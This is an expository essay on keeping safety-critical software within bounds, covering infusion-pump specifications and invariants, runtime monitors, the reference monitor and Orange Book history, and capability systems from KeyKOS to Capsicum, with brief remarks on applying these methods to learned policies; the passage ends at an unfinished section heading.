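# Correct-by-construction and runtime enforcement in safety-critical software, and what carries over to learned systems

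## Three ways to keep software within bounds

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or destroy something of great value. It runs in aircraft, trains and medical devices, and engineers keep it within bounds in three ways. *Correct-by-construction* methods use a program's language, its design or a proof to rule out a stated class of failure before the program runs. *Runtime enforcement* checks each action just before it happens and blocks or replaces the forbidden ones. *Detection* looks for evidence that an attack or a failure is probably under way, so that someone or something can respond. All three were developed for programs that people wrote line by line, but a growing number of systems now contain a *learned policy*, a mapping from situations to actions that is produced by training rather than written by hand. How much of each method carries over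 to learned policies depends on what the method needs in order to work.

### A pump that must not overdose

A patient-controlled pain pump, a type of infusion pump, is simple enough to show all three. It delivers a slow background flow of painkiller, plus an extra dose, called a bolus, when the patient presses a button. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in those years, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). One pump occasionally registered a single keystroke as two, which could turn a 10 into a 100.

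To prevent an overdose, we first have to define one. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. A first attempt for the pump might be that it never delivers more than a prescribed limit of L units from one syringe. This is a *safety property*, a requirement whose every violation occurs at an identifiable moment in a single run. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalize this idea in *Defining Liveness*, treating a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set. For the pump, that beginning ends when the total passes L, because the pump cannot take the drug back.

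"The pump eventually delivers every bolus it has accepted" is a different sort of requirement, because at any moment the dose may still be on its way. Alpern and Schneider call this *liveness*, and they proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A patient needs both, since a pump that never starts its motor satisfies the dose limit.

### Ruling the overdose out in advance

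Programming languages can enforce some bounds through types, the categories into which a compiler sorts values. For example, the routine that drives the motor might accept only values of type PermittedDose, which can be obtained only from a routine that first subtracts the dose from the remaining allowance. If a programmer sends a raw number from the keypad to the motor, the compiler reports an error, and the program cannot be installed until she fixes it.

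Types of this kind keep raw numbers away from the motor, but they do not show that the subtraction is right. To show that, engineers use proof or exhaustive checking of a model. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) applies SPARK, a subset of Ada with automatic provers, to a model of the T34, a widely used syringe pump. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* starts from the FDA's reference model of a pain pump, translates it into a network of state diagrams with clocks, and establishes its safety properties on those diagrams before the software is built.

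Proofs of safety properties rely on invariants. An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds in every state the program can reach.

Suppose the pump keeps its running total, n, in a 64-bit register, which can hold any whole number from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. The total starts at 0. At each step, if n is less than L, the program delivers one unit and adds 1 to n; otherwise it does nothing. Two checks establish that n ≤ L in every state the pump can reach.

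- **The start.** n is 0, and 0 ≤ L whatever L is.
- **The step.** Suppose n ≤ L before the step. If n < L, the new total is n + 1, and because both are whole numbers, n + 1 ≤ L. The register cannot overflow and wrap round to zero, since L itself fits in it. If n = L, the program does nothing and n is still L.

This proof covers every value the register can hold without listing any of them. Testing the values one at a time, at a billion per second, would take about 585 years.

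A condition can hold in every reachable state and still fail the step check. Suppose the motor delivers two units at a time, the limit is 1,000, and the programmer has written the test as "if n is not equal to 1,000, deliver two more". The total n goes 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000, where the pump stops, so n never exceeds 1,000. But the condition n ≤ 1,000 fails the step check because it also allows 999, which no run reaches, and from 999 the next total is 1,001. The solution is to prove the stronger condition that n is even and at most 1,000. Zero satisfies it, and an even number below 1,000 is at most 998, so adding two gives an even number no greater than 1,000.

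In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) uses the term *inductive invariant* for a condition that passes the step check even from unreachable states, and argues that understanding why an algorithm is correct requires knowing its inductive invariant. It is less clear whether anyone can find a usable one for a learned policy. The failed check also revealed a practical weakness. If an electrical fault flips the lowest bit of 998, the register holds 999, the total stays odd and never equals 1,000, and the pump runs until the syringe is empty. Writing the test as "if n is at most 998" removes that weakness and has no drawback.

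### Refusing the command

Runtime enforcement puts a gate between the motor and whatever decides the doses. The gate compares each command with the limit and passes it, blocks it or substitutes a smaller one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend such guards where a result is hard to construct but easier to check. Dosing fits that description because choosing the right dose takes pharmacology, while checking it against the limit takes an addition and a comparison. A gate can only block or replace commands, and there are requirements that no monitor can enforce.

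A gate also protects only against what its specification covers. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2024) examines the published requirements for a realistic pain pump, which engineers wrote at the FDA's request as a model for industry. Under these requirements, the pump must refuse a bolus that would take the total dose within a moving window, such as the last four hours, past the limit, but there is no such check on the background flow.

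A hypothetical example shows how this leads to an overdose. The limit is 6 ml in any four hours, the background flow is 1 ml an hour, and each bolus is 1 ml. The patient starts the pump and takes four boluses in the first hour. The gate allows all four because its four-hour window includes at least three hours before the pump started, and so contains at most 5 ml. The background flow then continues, and the total in the window passes 6 ml just after the second hour and reaches 8 ml at the fourth.

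Vašíček and colleagues found the flaw by automated reasoning on a logical model of the requirements. The search started from an ordinary scenario with a single bolus, left the limit and the length of the window open, and found an overdose after 38 minutes. The people who wrote the requirements confirmed that the omission was unintentional. The same search found no overdose once the missing rule was added, though Vašíček and colleagues do not call this a proof of safety.

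No part malfunctions in this overdose, and a proof that the gate meets its requirements would not have prevented it. The same has happened in aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, and to the hazard analysis and assumptions about the environment that the requirements were based on.

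### Noticing that something is wrong

An alarm can respond to evidence of a possible problem, so it does not need a rule that separates every forbidden action from every permitted one. Twelve presses of the pump's button in ten minutes may mean severe pain, a stuck switch or a visitor pressing on the patient's behalf, and a nurse can find out which. *Toward the model based development of a GPCA reference implementation* lists over-infusion from too many bolus requests among the pump's hazards. The listed responses are an alarm and a log entry, with flow sensors to measure how much drug actually reaches the patient.

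Detection can err in both directions. The defects in the FDA's reports included pumps that gave no alarm when a problem occurred and pumps that sounded an alarm when there was no problem. Detection also takes time, and on its own it can only limit harm that has already begun. In the requirements that Vašíček and colleagues studied, one passage calls for an alarm once the flow has exceeded the prescribed rate for 10 seconds, and another allows a full minute. A shorter delay causes more false alarms from brief disturbances, while a longer one lets more of the drug reach the patient. Either way, someone has to respond to the alarm.

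Detection is also different from bug finding. The search that exposed the missing rule examined a set of requirements before any patient was connected, and it led to a correction. The FDA likewise offered to run manufacturers' code through static analysis, which looks for programming errors without running the program. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, classify such work as fault removal, which they distinguish from fault tolerance, the means of avoiding failure while faults are still present. Removing bugs makes failures rarer but doesn't protect against a bug that nobody has found. An alarm on the running pump may catch that bug's effects.

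### What everything else depends on

The three methods usually have to be combined. A gate is itself a program and can be wrong. The counter above is a small gate, since it blocks delivery once n reaches L, and the two checks are its proof of correctness. An alarm can then monitor the flow sensor in case the motor keeps turning after the gate signals it to stop.

With this arrangement, only a few parts need to be trusted. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, describe the *trusted computing base* as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. In the pump, the base includes the gate, the register that holds n, the processor and the motor driver. The program that chooses the doses can stay outside, however complicated it is, because the gate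 checks whatever it requests. A large part of the work is correctly identifying what belongs in the base. The keypad does if the nurse enters L through it, because a zero key that registers twice would raise the limit tenfold, and the gate would then enforce the wrong number.

Parts outside the base can still do milder harm. Lampson and colleagues ask that a system be "fail-secure", meaning that when an untrusted part fails, the system may refuse something it should have allowed, but not the reverse. Refusal can also be dangerous on a pump, because the needle can clot if the flow stops. Certain alarms in the published requirements therefore switch the pump to a minimal flow instead of halting it. Someone has to decide what the safe fallback is and write it into the specification.

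### Accidents and adversaries

Random faults such as a flipped bit or a bouncing key don't target a system's weak point, but an attacker looks for it. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which must survive random errors, with "Satan's computer", a phrase from Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, where an intelligent opponent makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

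Evidence that a failure is rare is more useful against accidents than against attackers. Suppose one command sequence in a billion gets past the gate. If sequences occur at random, that may be an acceptable risk. Safety engineers work with such figures, and Bloomfield and Rushby give a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour as an example of a reliability target. But an attacker who has read the code sends the one bad sequence on the first attempt, so its rarity gives no protection. Duplicate sensors have the same weakness. Two of them rarely break at the same moment by chance, but a trick that fools one will probably fool the other.

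Assumptions that are reasonable for careful staff can fail against someone who intends harm. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) models a pain pump that must not administer medicine after a power failure, because it can then no longer monitor the amount or frequency of the doses. The modelled pump meets this requirement as long as the nurse follows the workflow, which does not include unplugging the pump during treatment. A cleaner might unplug it by accident once in a few years, but someone who wanted to cause an overdose would do it on purpose.

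### Four questions for any guarantee

Judging a claim of protection requires knowing what its makers guaranteed, what they assumed, what it took to achieve, and what still failed. A recent proof about a dosing device shows how much these details can differ from the headline claim. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) models a device in which a small neural network, with five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, chooses each dose. It proves that the drug's concentration never exceeds a safe level, at any future time and after any number of doses.

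The argument works like the one for the counter. Before the first dose, the concentration is within the limit. By the time of each later dose, the concentration from earlier doses is past its peak and falling, so from then on it can add no more than its current level, and the new dose can add no more than its own peak. An automatic solver called Marabou verified that, for every permitted input, the network chooses a dose whose peak plus the current level stays within the limit.

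The proof relies on considerable assumptions. Doses must be far enough apart for each to reach its peak before the next, and the body must absorb and clear the drug as the model's equations describe. Marabou's result covers patients aged 18 to 89 with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 degrees. The proof about the device is machine-checked, meaning a small, trusted program has verified every step, but that program accepts Marabou's result about the network without checking it. Marabou is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with Vehicle, the tool that carries its result into the proof. The proof took about 1,200 lines, plus additions to the mathematical library it uses. There is no failure data yet, because the device is a model and has no record of use like the one the FDA holds for real pumps.

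## The reference monitor, 1972 to the VAX security kernel

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Its Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to classify a mission, and it wanted to handle those missions on mainframes that uncleared staff also used. No operating system on the market could keep a secret from a determined user who wrote his own programs. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the military's response. A Defense Science Board task force, which met from 1967 to 1969, concluded that the technology of the day could not protect classified information on a system open to uncleared users. The Air Force still needed such systems, so it convened a panel of experts that met six times in 1972. The panel's report, by the consultant James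 Anderson, set out the idea of a *reference monitor*: a checker that every access must pass through, that no program can tamper with, and that is small enough to analyse.

### Why patching failed

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports successful break-ins on systems that were supposed to be secure because every known bug had been fixed. The cause was the way the machines controlled access to memory. A processor ran either in user mode, where the hardware checked each memory reference, or in supervisor mode, where it usually did not. The operating system needed access to users' memory to serve their requests, and the hardware had no convenient way to grant it only that access, so nearly all of the operating system ran in supervisor mode. It had 100,000 instructions or more, and a mistake in any of them could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

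For example, a user might ask a service routine to write its result to an address inside the operating system. The user had no right to write there, but the routine did, and on most systems the routine could not determine who had called it.

Patches fixed individual mistakes without changing this structure. Anderson thought they mainly hid the ways in, and that the vendor's next update might well open another. A failed attempt to break in also gave little assurance, because the testers might have missed a route that somebody else would find.

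Anderson therefore proposed to put all the checking into one mechanism, the reference monitor, and make it trustworthy. The system has to invoke the monitor on every access, including accesses by the operating system itself, because an attacker needs only one unchecked path. No program can be allowed to alter it. It also has to be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it is correct. The part of the operating system that contains the monitor is called the *security kernel*. If the kernel is correct, mistakes in the rest of the operating system no longer endanger the secrets.

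### One file access

Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance uses a text editor to open a file. On the kind of hardware Anderson recommended, the access would go roughly as follows.

1. The editor calls the operating system and asks to read the file. The call transfers control to the security kernel.
2. The kernel looks up which user the editor is working for. It takes the answer from its own records and ignores anything the editor supplies.
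3. The kernel compares the request with that user's authorizations. These cover the kind of access as well as the file, so permission to read does not include permission to write.
4. If the user lacks the authorization, the editor receives an error. Otherwise the kernel adds a *descriptor* to the editor's table, an entry that records where the file's data sits in memory and what the editor may do with it.
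5. From then on, the hardware checks each read or write against the descriptor. Doing this in software would be too slow for general programming.

Operating-system routines that act for the analyst are limited to the same table. If he tricks one of them into writing to a forbidden address, the hardware blocks the write. Anderson drew these ideas from earlier research on capabilities, unforgeable tokens that name an object and grant rights to it.

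Checking each access against a list still doesn't stop a program from leaking its user's files. Suppose a colleague cleared for Top Secret runs a game that the analyst wrote, and the game secretly copies her files to a file he can read. She is allowed to read her files and write to his, so every access passes the check. Projects that followed the report prevented such leaks with *mandatory* rules. Every file carries a label such as Secret, and a program that can read Top Secret data may not write to anything with a lower label, even if its user wants it to.

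### What a monitor can enforce

Anderson's report describes how to build a checker but does not settle which rules a checker can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* answered that question in 2000 for monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it before a forbidden one.

He describes such a monitor as a *security automaton*. It has a set of states, including at least one initial state, and a set of input symbols that stand for the steps a program can take. For each state and symbol, a transition function gives the possible next states. If there are none, the monitor halts the program before it takes the step.

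One of Schneider's examples, slightly adapted, is the rule that a program must not send anything over the network after it has read a secret file. The automaton for this rule needs only two states, "clean" (the initial state) and "has read". In "clean" it accepts every step, and reading a secret file moves it to "has read", where it accepts every step except a send.

| Step the program attempts | State before | Result | State after |
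|---|---|---|---|
| Send a greeting | clean | allowed | clean |
| Read a public file | clean | allowed | clean |
| Read a secret file | clean | allowed | has read |
| Sort a list | has read | allowed | has read |
| Send the time of day | has read | program halted | none |

The last line shows that such a simple rule can block a harmless message, since the time of day was no secret. The rule also works only if its definition of "send" is complete. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deeply buried, and whoever writes the automaton has to find them all. Similar rules for AI agents have the same problem.

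Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a monitor enforces a rule exactly, and a run breaks that rule. The monitor must halt the run after a finite number of steps. It has no information about later steps, so it would also halt every other run that starts the same way. If the rule allowed any of those runs, the monitor would not be enforcing it exactly. Every forbidden run must therefore have a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property.

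The converse is false, because there are safety properties that no such monitor can enforce. "No user waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, since the violation occurs at an identifiable moment. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. It can instead limit the number of execution steps, but that doesn't guarantee a wait of ten seconds or less. The problem is worse for physical machines, which may keep moving after their software stops.

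### Holding an action back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can do more than halt the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* defines monitors that can also insert actions of their own or suppress the program's actions while letting it continue. A monitor that can do both is called an *edit automaton*.

Suppose a shop's program must deliver the goods whenever it charges a customer. This is not a safety property, because after a charge, a later delivery can still satisfy the rule. A monitor that can only halt the program has no good option when the program attempts a charge. If it allows the charge, the program may stop there and never deliver. If it halts the program, it also prevents sales in which the goods would have been delivered.

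An edit automaton suppresses the charge to the customer and records it. If the program later makes the delivery, the automaton inserts the charge just before the delivery. Otherwise, the customer is never charged.

This only works if the charge can be delayed and the program can continue without it. A program that needs the bank's reply before it ships anything could not proceed. Many physical actions, such as braking, cannot be delayed either.

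### Secrets that leak across runs

The Air Force's systems were meant to keep secrets from people without clearance, and this requirement is a property of a program's possible runs taken together, not of any single run. For example, two programs might each read one secret bit. The first always prints 0, which tells an onlooker nothing about the secret, and the second prints the bit itself. When the bit is 0, their runs look the same. A monitor that observes only one run can't tell the programs apart, because they differ only in what they would print if the bit were 1.

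Halting a program can create a leak. Suppose a program prints a random bit that is independent of a secret bit, and a monitor halts the program whenever the two bits differ. Any bit the program still prints reveals the secret. This cannot happen with safety properties, because removing some of a program's possible runs cannot make the remaining ones unsafe.

Schneider concludes that a monitor can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule that implies their absence. The ban on sending after reading is such a rule, as are the mandatory rules for files. These rules also block harmless actions, and they don't cover channels their designers did not foresee. For example, a Top Secret program could leak a secret one bit at a time by locking and unlocking a shared file in a pattern while a program without clearance tests the lock. Kernel engineers in the 1970s found that they could slow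 such *covert channels* down but could not remove them all without making the system too slow for its legitimate users.

### From Multics to the Orange Book

The panel recommended building a prototype on Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell. MIT had developed Multics with security as a design goal. The Air Force, Honeywell and others began to restructure it around a security kernel, but the funding collapsed in 1976, early in the design phase.

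Even without the kernel, Multics was unusually secure for its time. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) look back at their tests of the system for the Air Force. Honeywell shipped the Multics security features to every customer, and the system's main programming language, PL/I, made buffer overflows rare. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which is easy to do by mistake in C. Multics was also small by later standards. Karger and Schell compare its 628 kilobytes of executable code with 1,767 for SELinux, which adds mandatory controls to Linux.

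Their tests nevertheless found serious vulnerabilities. Karger and Schell consider it much more important that the tests showed an attacker could plant malicious code in the protection mechanism itself. Finding a few hidden instructions in a system of that size is close to hopeless, which is a strong argument for Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small. Even so, they concluded in 2002 that current products generally lacked many of the techniques Multics had used, let alone the security kernel they had considered essential.

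After 1976 the Defense Department gradually moved from paying contractors to build secure systems to publishing criteria and evaluating products that computer companies were already selling. The criteria appeared in 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book after its cover. It ranked products from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Mandatory rules began at B1. For A1, the developers also had to show, partly by formal proof, that the system's design agreed with a mathematical model of its security policy.

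That proof covered only the design. Any line of code can depart from a sound design, so a system rated A1 could still have exploitable bugs. Drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, that required a proof of the source code, but the final version moved it to a speculative section on what might come later. The first proof of a whole kernel's code came in 2009, with seL4.

### The VAX security kernel

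Digital Equipment Corporation aimed for A1 with its VAX computers. Rewriting a full operating system to that standard would have been very difficult and would have forced customers to give up their existing programs. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) instead describes a kernel built as a *virtual-machine monitor*, a layer of software that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Digital's ordinary operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX-32, ran on top of it with their standard interfaces and applications.

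With this design, one VMS system for Secret work and another for Top Secret work can run on the same VAX. The kernel controls which storage and devices each virtual machine can reach, and does not need to interpret the files inside either one. A bug in VMS exposes only what that virtual machine could already reach. For the purpose of keeping the levels apart, VMS and all its applications are therefore outside the trusted computing base.

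The drawback is that users on different virtual machines cannot easily share individual files. Anderson anticipated this in 1972, when he wrote that virtual machines might suit systems whose users needed to share only the hardware.

An extra layer beneath the operating system also slows the system, and the developers worked hard to limit this. The kernel ran well enough that Karger and colleagues did much of its development in virtual machines running on it. That is decent evidence that programmers could work on it all day, though it does not show how much the kernel slowed a customer's workload.

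Digital cancelled the A1 evaluation in 1990. Lipner, who had served on Anderson's panel, attributes the decision to an insufficient market.

### Did the technology fail, or the market?

Other vendors also found few customers. Lipner lists 76 Orange Book evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same products. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only four were at A1. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for the PC, then gave it to a consulting company rather than continue to market it.

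Anderson's panel assumed that the government would specify secure systems and suppliers would build them. By the 1980s the government was too small a part of the computer market for this to work, and commercial customers did not want mandatory controls. Even in the Air Force, two commands had estimated in 1972 that less than one percent of their data was classified, and a buyer had to accept restrictions on the whole system to protect that small part.

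Evaluation was also expensive and hard to predict. Early drafts of the Orange Book named IBM's access-control product RACF as a candidate for C2, but it received only C1 because it did not ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the system down too much. Evaluators later demanded extensive design documents even for C2 and B1 products, and vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use.

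Two systems provide good evidence that the technology itself could work. Honeywell's SCOMP, a minicomputer with its own security kernel, reached A1, and an updated version was still on sale in 2014. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) describes LOCK, a seven-year project that set out to meet or exceed A1 and led to a product, the Standard Mail Guard. Both began as government-funded work for specialised uses, where a customer was willing to pay for high assurance.

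The mandatory rules were the weak part. The Naval Research Laboratory tested them on military email in the Military Message Experiment and found the system almost unusable. Under such rules, a program that has opened a Secret message cannot send an unclassified reply, even if the reply contains nothing secret. Designers had to exempt certain "trusted processes" from the rules, but each exempt program joins the trusted computing base and weakens the case for a small monitor.

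The immediate cause of failure was commercial, but customers had a sound technical reason for staying away. The monitors could enforce a precise rule, but that rule did not match the way people worked. It is less clear how well the A1 systems would have resisted determined attackers, because so few were ever in use. Lipner notes that evaluated products did no better than others once outside researchers began to look for flaws in the late 1990s. Most evaluations were at the lower classes, though, so this is weak evidence about A1.

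### Monitors inside the program

Runtime enforcement spread more widely in a lower-overhead form that puts the checks in the program itself. In *software fault isolation*, a tool edits a program before it runs, adding instructions around each risky memory access. Suppose the program may use only addresses from 7,000,000 to 7,999,999. Before each write, the added code replaces the leading digit of the address with a 7, so a write to 3,214,500 goes to 7,214,500 instead. Real systems do the same with binary digits, which takes only an instruction or two. A faulty program can then corrupt only the data in its own address range.

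The program must not be able to jump over the added code. One solution is to reserve a register, a storage slot in the processor, for corrected addresses and allow memory writes only through it. If the program jumps past the correction, the register still holds a safe address.

Schneider and his colleague Úlfar Erlingsson extended the technique from memory protection to any policy that a security automaton can express. Their prototypes, for Intel processors and for Java, stored the automaton's state in variables that the original program could not reach, and added code to update the state and halt the program if it was about to violate the policy. For the rule about secret files, the added code records each read and checks that record before each send. The editing tool can omit a check if it can prove in advance that the check would always pass, which reduces the runtime overhead. The drawback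 is that the editing tool becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Web browsers now use closely related methods to run WebAssembly, a compact code format for programs delivered with web pages. Each program gets its own block of memory and cannot reach anything outside it. This guarantees much less than the Air Force wanted, since it does not stop a program from leaking data it has legitimately received, but it requires no file labels or user clearances.

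## Capability systems, from KeyKOS to CHERI

A reference monitor allows or denies an access based on whom the program is acting for. When a program acts for two parties at once, it has the rights of both, and the monitor cannot determine which party a given request serves. Capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that Anderson's design drew on, avoid this problem because a program must present the token for the particular right it is using.

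Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits the term "capability" to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who proposed in 1966 that each computation should have its own list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and records what the computation may do with it. The program refers to an object by its position in the list, for example when it asks to write to object 3. It has no way to name an object outside the list, so it cannot request access to one.

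Most operating systems instead give each file an *access-control list* of the users who may read or change it. A program can request any file whose name it knows or guesses, and the system checks the list.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The standard argument for capabilities comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler that was kept in a directory called SYSX and could write debugging output to any file the customer named.

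Tymshare's staff later made the compiler collect statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also contained the company's billing records in a file called BILL. One customer found out the name BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.

| Stage | At Tymshare | With capabilities |
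|---|---|---|
| Staff set up the compiler | It receives the right to write to any file in SYSX | It receives one capability, for writing to STAT |
| The customer chooses an output file | He types the name of BILL | He must supply a capability, and he has none for BILL |
| The compiler writes the debugging output | It passes on the name, and the system sees that the compiler may write in SYSX | It writes through the capability the customer supplied |
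| The compiler writes its statistics | It passes on the name STAT, under the same licence | It uses its own capability for STAT |
| Outcome | Debugging output replaces the bills | The customer cannot reach the bills |

Every check at Tymshare worked as specified. Hardy explains why the obvious repairs don't work. The compiler could refuse to write output to SYSX, but some customers might have a good reason to put it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but it would then need updating for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own rights and the customer's. This prevented the attack, but other programs needed more than two sources of authority, and some of that authority had nothing to do with files.

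*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses *ambient authority* to mean authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Unix file permissions work this way, because a program cannot specify which of its rights it is using to open a file. Without ambient authority, programmers can avoid confused deputies, but they still have to be careful, because a badly written compiler could send the customer's debugging output through its own capability for STAT.

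### Delegation and restriction in KeyKOS

Tymshare began developing KeyKOS, a capability-based operating system, in 1975 and put it into production in 1983. It had to serve customers who did not trust one another, according to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues. A later version of its kernel had about 20,000 lines of C. Only the kernel could read or create the bits of a capability, which KeyKOS called a *key*. KeyKOS stored keys separately from ordinary data, so a program could ask the kernel to use the key in slot 5 but could not create a key by writing the right bits.

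A KeyKOS program delegated authority by sending a message with up to four keys. It could send only keys it held, and only to a program for which it also held a key. For example, an editor could send a spelling checker the key to one document, and the checker would gain no access to the user's other files. At Tymshare, by contrast, the compiler had all the authority of the customer who ran it. KeyKOS also used keys for computing resources. A program needed a *meter* key to use the processor, and it stopped when the meter reached zero.

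Read-only access is simple to enforce for a single page of data but harder for a folder, because a folder may contain keys that permit writing. A program with read-only access to the folder could take out such a key and use it to change a document. In *Security in KeyKOS*, Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues describe a *sense key* that weakens every key a program fetches through it, so the read-only restriction also covers everything reached through those keys. EROS, a later system with a similar design, has the same feature.

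*EROS* (Shapiro, Smith and Farber, 1999) reports that the system's basic operations generally took about as long as similar ones in Linux, although many engineers had expected capabilities to be slow. In the paper's tests, EROS created a process in 0.66 milliseconds, compared with 1.92 for Linux, but took 1.6 microseconds for a trivial system call, compared with 0.7. These tests timed single operations, so they don't show how fast a full application would run.

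### Taking access back

An old objection to capabilities is that nobody can revoke them. A file's owner can delete a name from an access-control list, but a capability stays with whoever holds it. Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, examined this conflict between sharing rights freely and revoking them later, and Miller and colleagues credit it with a solution.

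Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use her database for a week. She creates a small forwarding program and gives Bob a capability to the forwarder, not to the database. The forwarder passes Bob's requests to the database. At the end of the week, Alice has the forwarder discard its own capability to the database. Bob still holds his capability, but neither it nor any copies he gave to other people now provide access to the database. Miller and colleagues describe this as revoking the access without revoking the capability.

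She has to plan for this before she shares anything. The forwarder also has to control what passes through it. If the database sends Bob a direct capability to itself in a reply, he will still have access after the week ends. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that adding a layer to monitor the exchange is enough in some cases.

EROS also has a less selective way to revoke capabilities. Every object has a version number, and most capabilities record the version they were made for. When the system raises an object's number, all existing capabilities to that object stop working.

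A forwarder can inspect requests as well as cut them off, which makes it useful for runtime enforcement. If the program that chooses an infusion pump's doses holds a capability to the dose-limiting gate but none to the motor, it cannot bypass the gate, however badly it behaves. Shapiro and colleagues describe a reference monitor for EROS that applies this principle by placing forwarding objects between a confined group of programs and everything outside.

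### Stopping authority from spreading

The other old objection is that capabilities spread out of control, since anyone who holds one can pass it on. Miller and colleagues trace much of the objection's influence to an argument that W. E. Boebert published in 1984 about the military's mandatory rules. Those rules stop a Secret program from writing to an unclassified file. Boebert imagined an unclassified program that stores its own write capability in such a file. The Secret program reads the capability from the file and uses it to write secrets where anyone can read them.

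This attack works only if a program can store a capability wherever it can store data. KeyKOS and EROS keep capabilities separate from data, so the system can let the Secret program read the file's data without letting it fetch any capabilities. The separation also stops the unclassified program from planting one. Researchers proved that EROS's confinement mechanism works, but Shapiro notes that they did not verify its implementation. A kernel bug could therefore still leak secrets.

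KeyKOS used this control to let companies run each other's software. For example, one company might own a secret pricing program, and another might want to run it on private sales data. The program's owner puts it in a *factory*, which produces sealed copies. Before using a copy, the data's owner has the system check which keys the copy would start with. If any key would let the program write to storage that the program's owner controls, the copy fails the check. Nobody has to analyse the program's code, because the program can send data only through the keys it holds.

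Rajunas and colleagues found that some covert channels remained. For instance, a program might time how long a shared page takes to load and infer whether another program has used it recently.

Gutmann (2015) objected to *Capability Myths Demolished* on a cryptography mailing list, arguing that anyone can "demolish" myths with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. KeyKOS is a partial answer, because it ran commercial services. Bomberger and colleagues report that several KeyKOS machines ran for more than three years without a logical interruption of service, though this is better evidence of reliability than of resistance to attack.

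Gutmann's criticism is stronger when an administrator needs to know who can reach a particular file. An access-control list shows much of this directly. In a capability system, the administrator has to trace every chain of capabilities that leads to the file, and in 1986 the KeyKOS tool for recording those connections was only a prototype.

### Adding capabilities to Unix

Hardy thought capabilities had to be the foundation of an operating system, and warned that adding them to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. But few users were willing to give up their existing software. Watson, Anderson and colleagues therefore extended Unix with capabilities in *Capsicum* and adapted existing programs to use them.

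Unix already had something similar. When a program opens a file, it receives a *file descriptor*, a number that it uses for later reads and writes. Miller and colleagues consider descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. The trouble is that an ordinary Unix program can also open more files by name, using all of its user's rights. Capsicum lets the program give up that power. A decompression program could use it roughly like this:

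1. The program opens the compressed file for reading and an output file for writing, under the usual Unix permissions.
2. It calls a function named cap_enter, which puts it in *capability mode*. From then on the kernel refuses to open files by their global names, and the program cannot leave the mode.
3. It decompresses the data. If a malicious file exploits a bug at this point, the attacker can corrupt the output but cannot open the user's other documents or connect to a server.

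An attacker who can trigger a bug before the second step gains access to everything the user can reach. A program that needs more files later must get them from a helper outside the sandbox. Developers therefore have to rework each program, but they can do this one program at a time. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, the early conversions included the Chromium browser, the decompression tool gzip and two network tools.

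Capsicum is also more precise than most alternatives. Unix has an unrelated feature called POSIX capabilities, which divides the administrator's powers into fixed groups. One group, as Miller and colleagues point out, lets a program change the ownership of any file on the system. A speaker at the 2025 BSDCan conference called such groups "privilege silos" because a program that needs one power in a group gets all the others too. Capsicum can limit a program to a single file. But its trusted computing base still includes the whole Unix kernel, which is far larger than the KeyKOS kernel.

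### Bounds on every pointer

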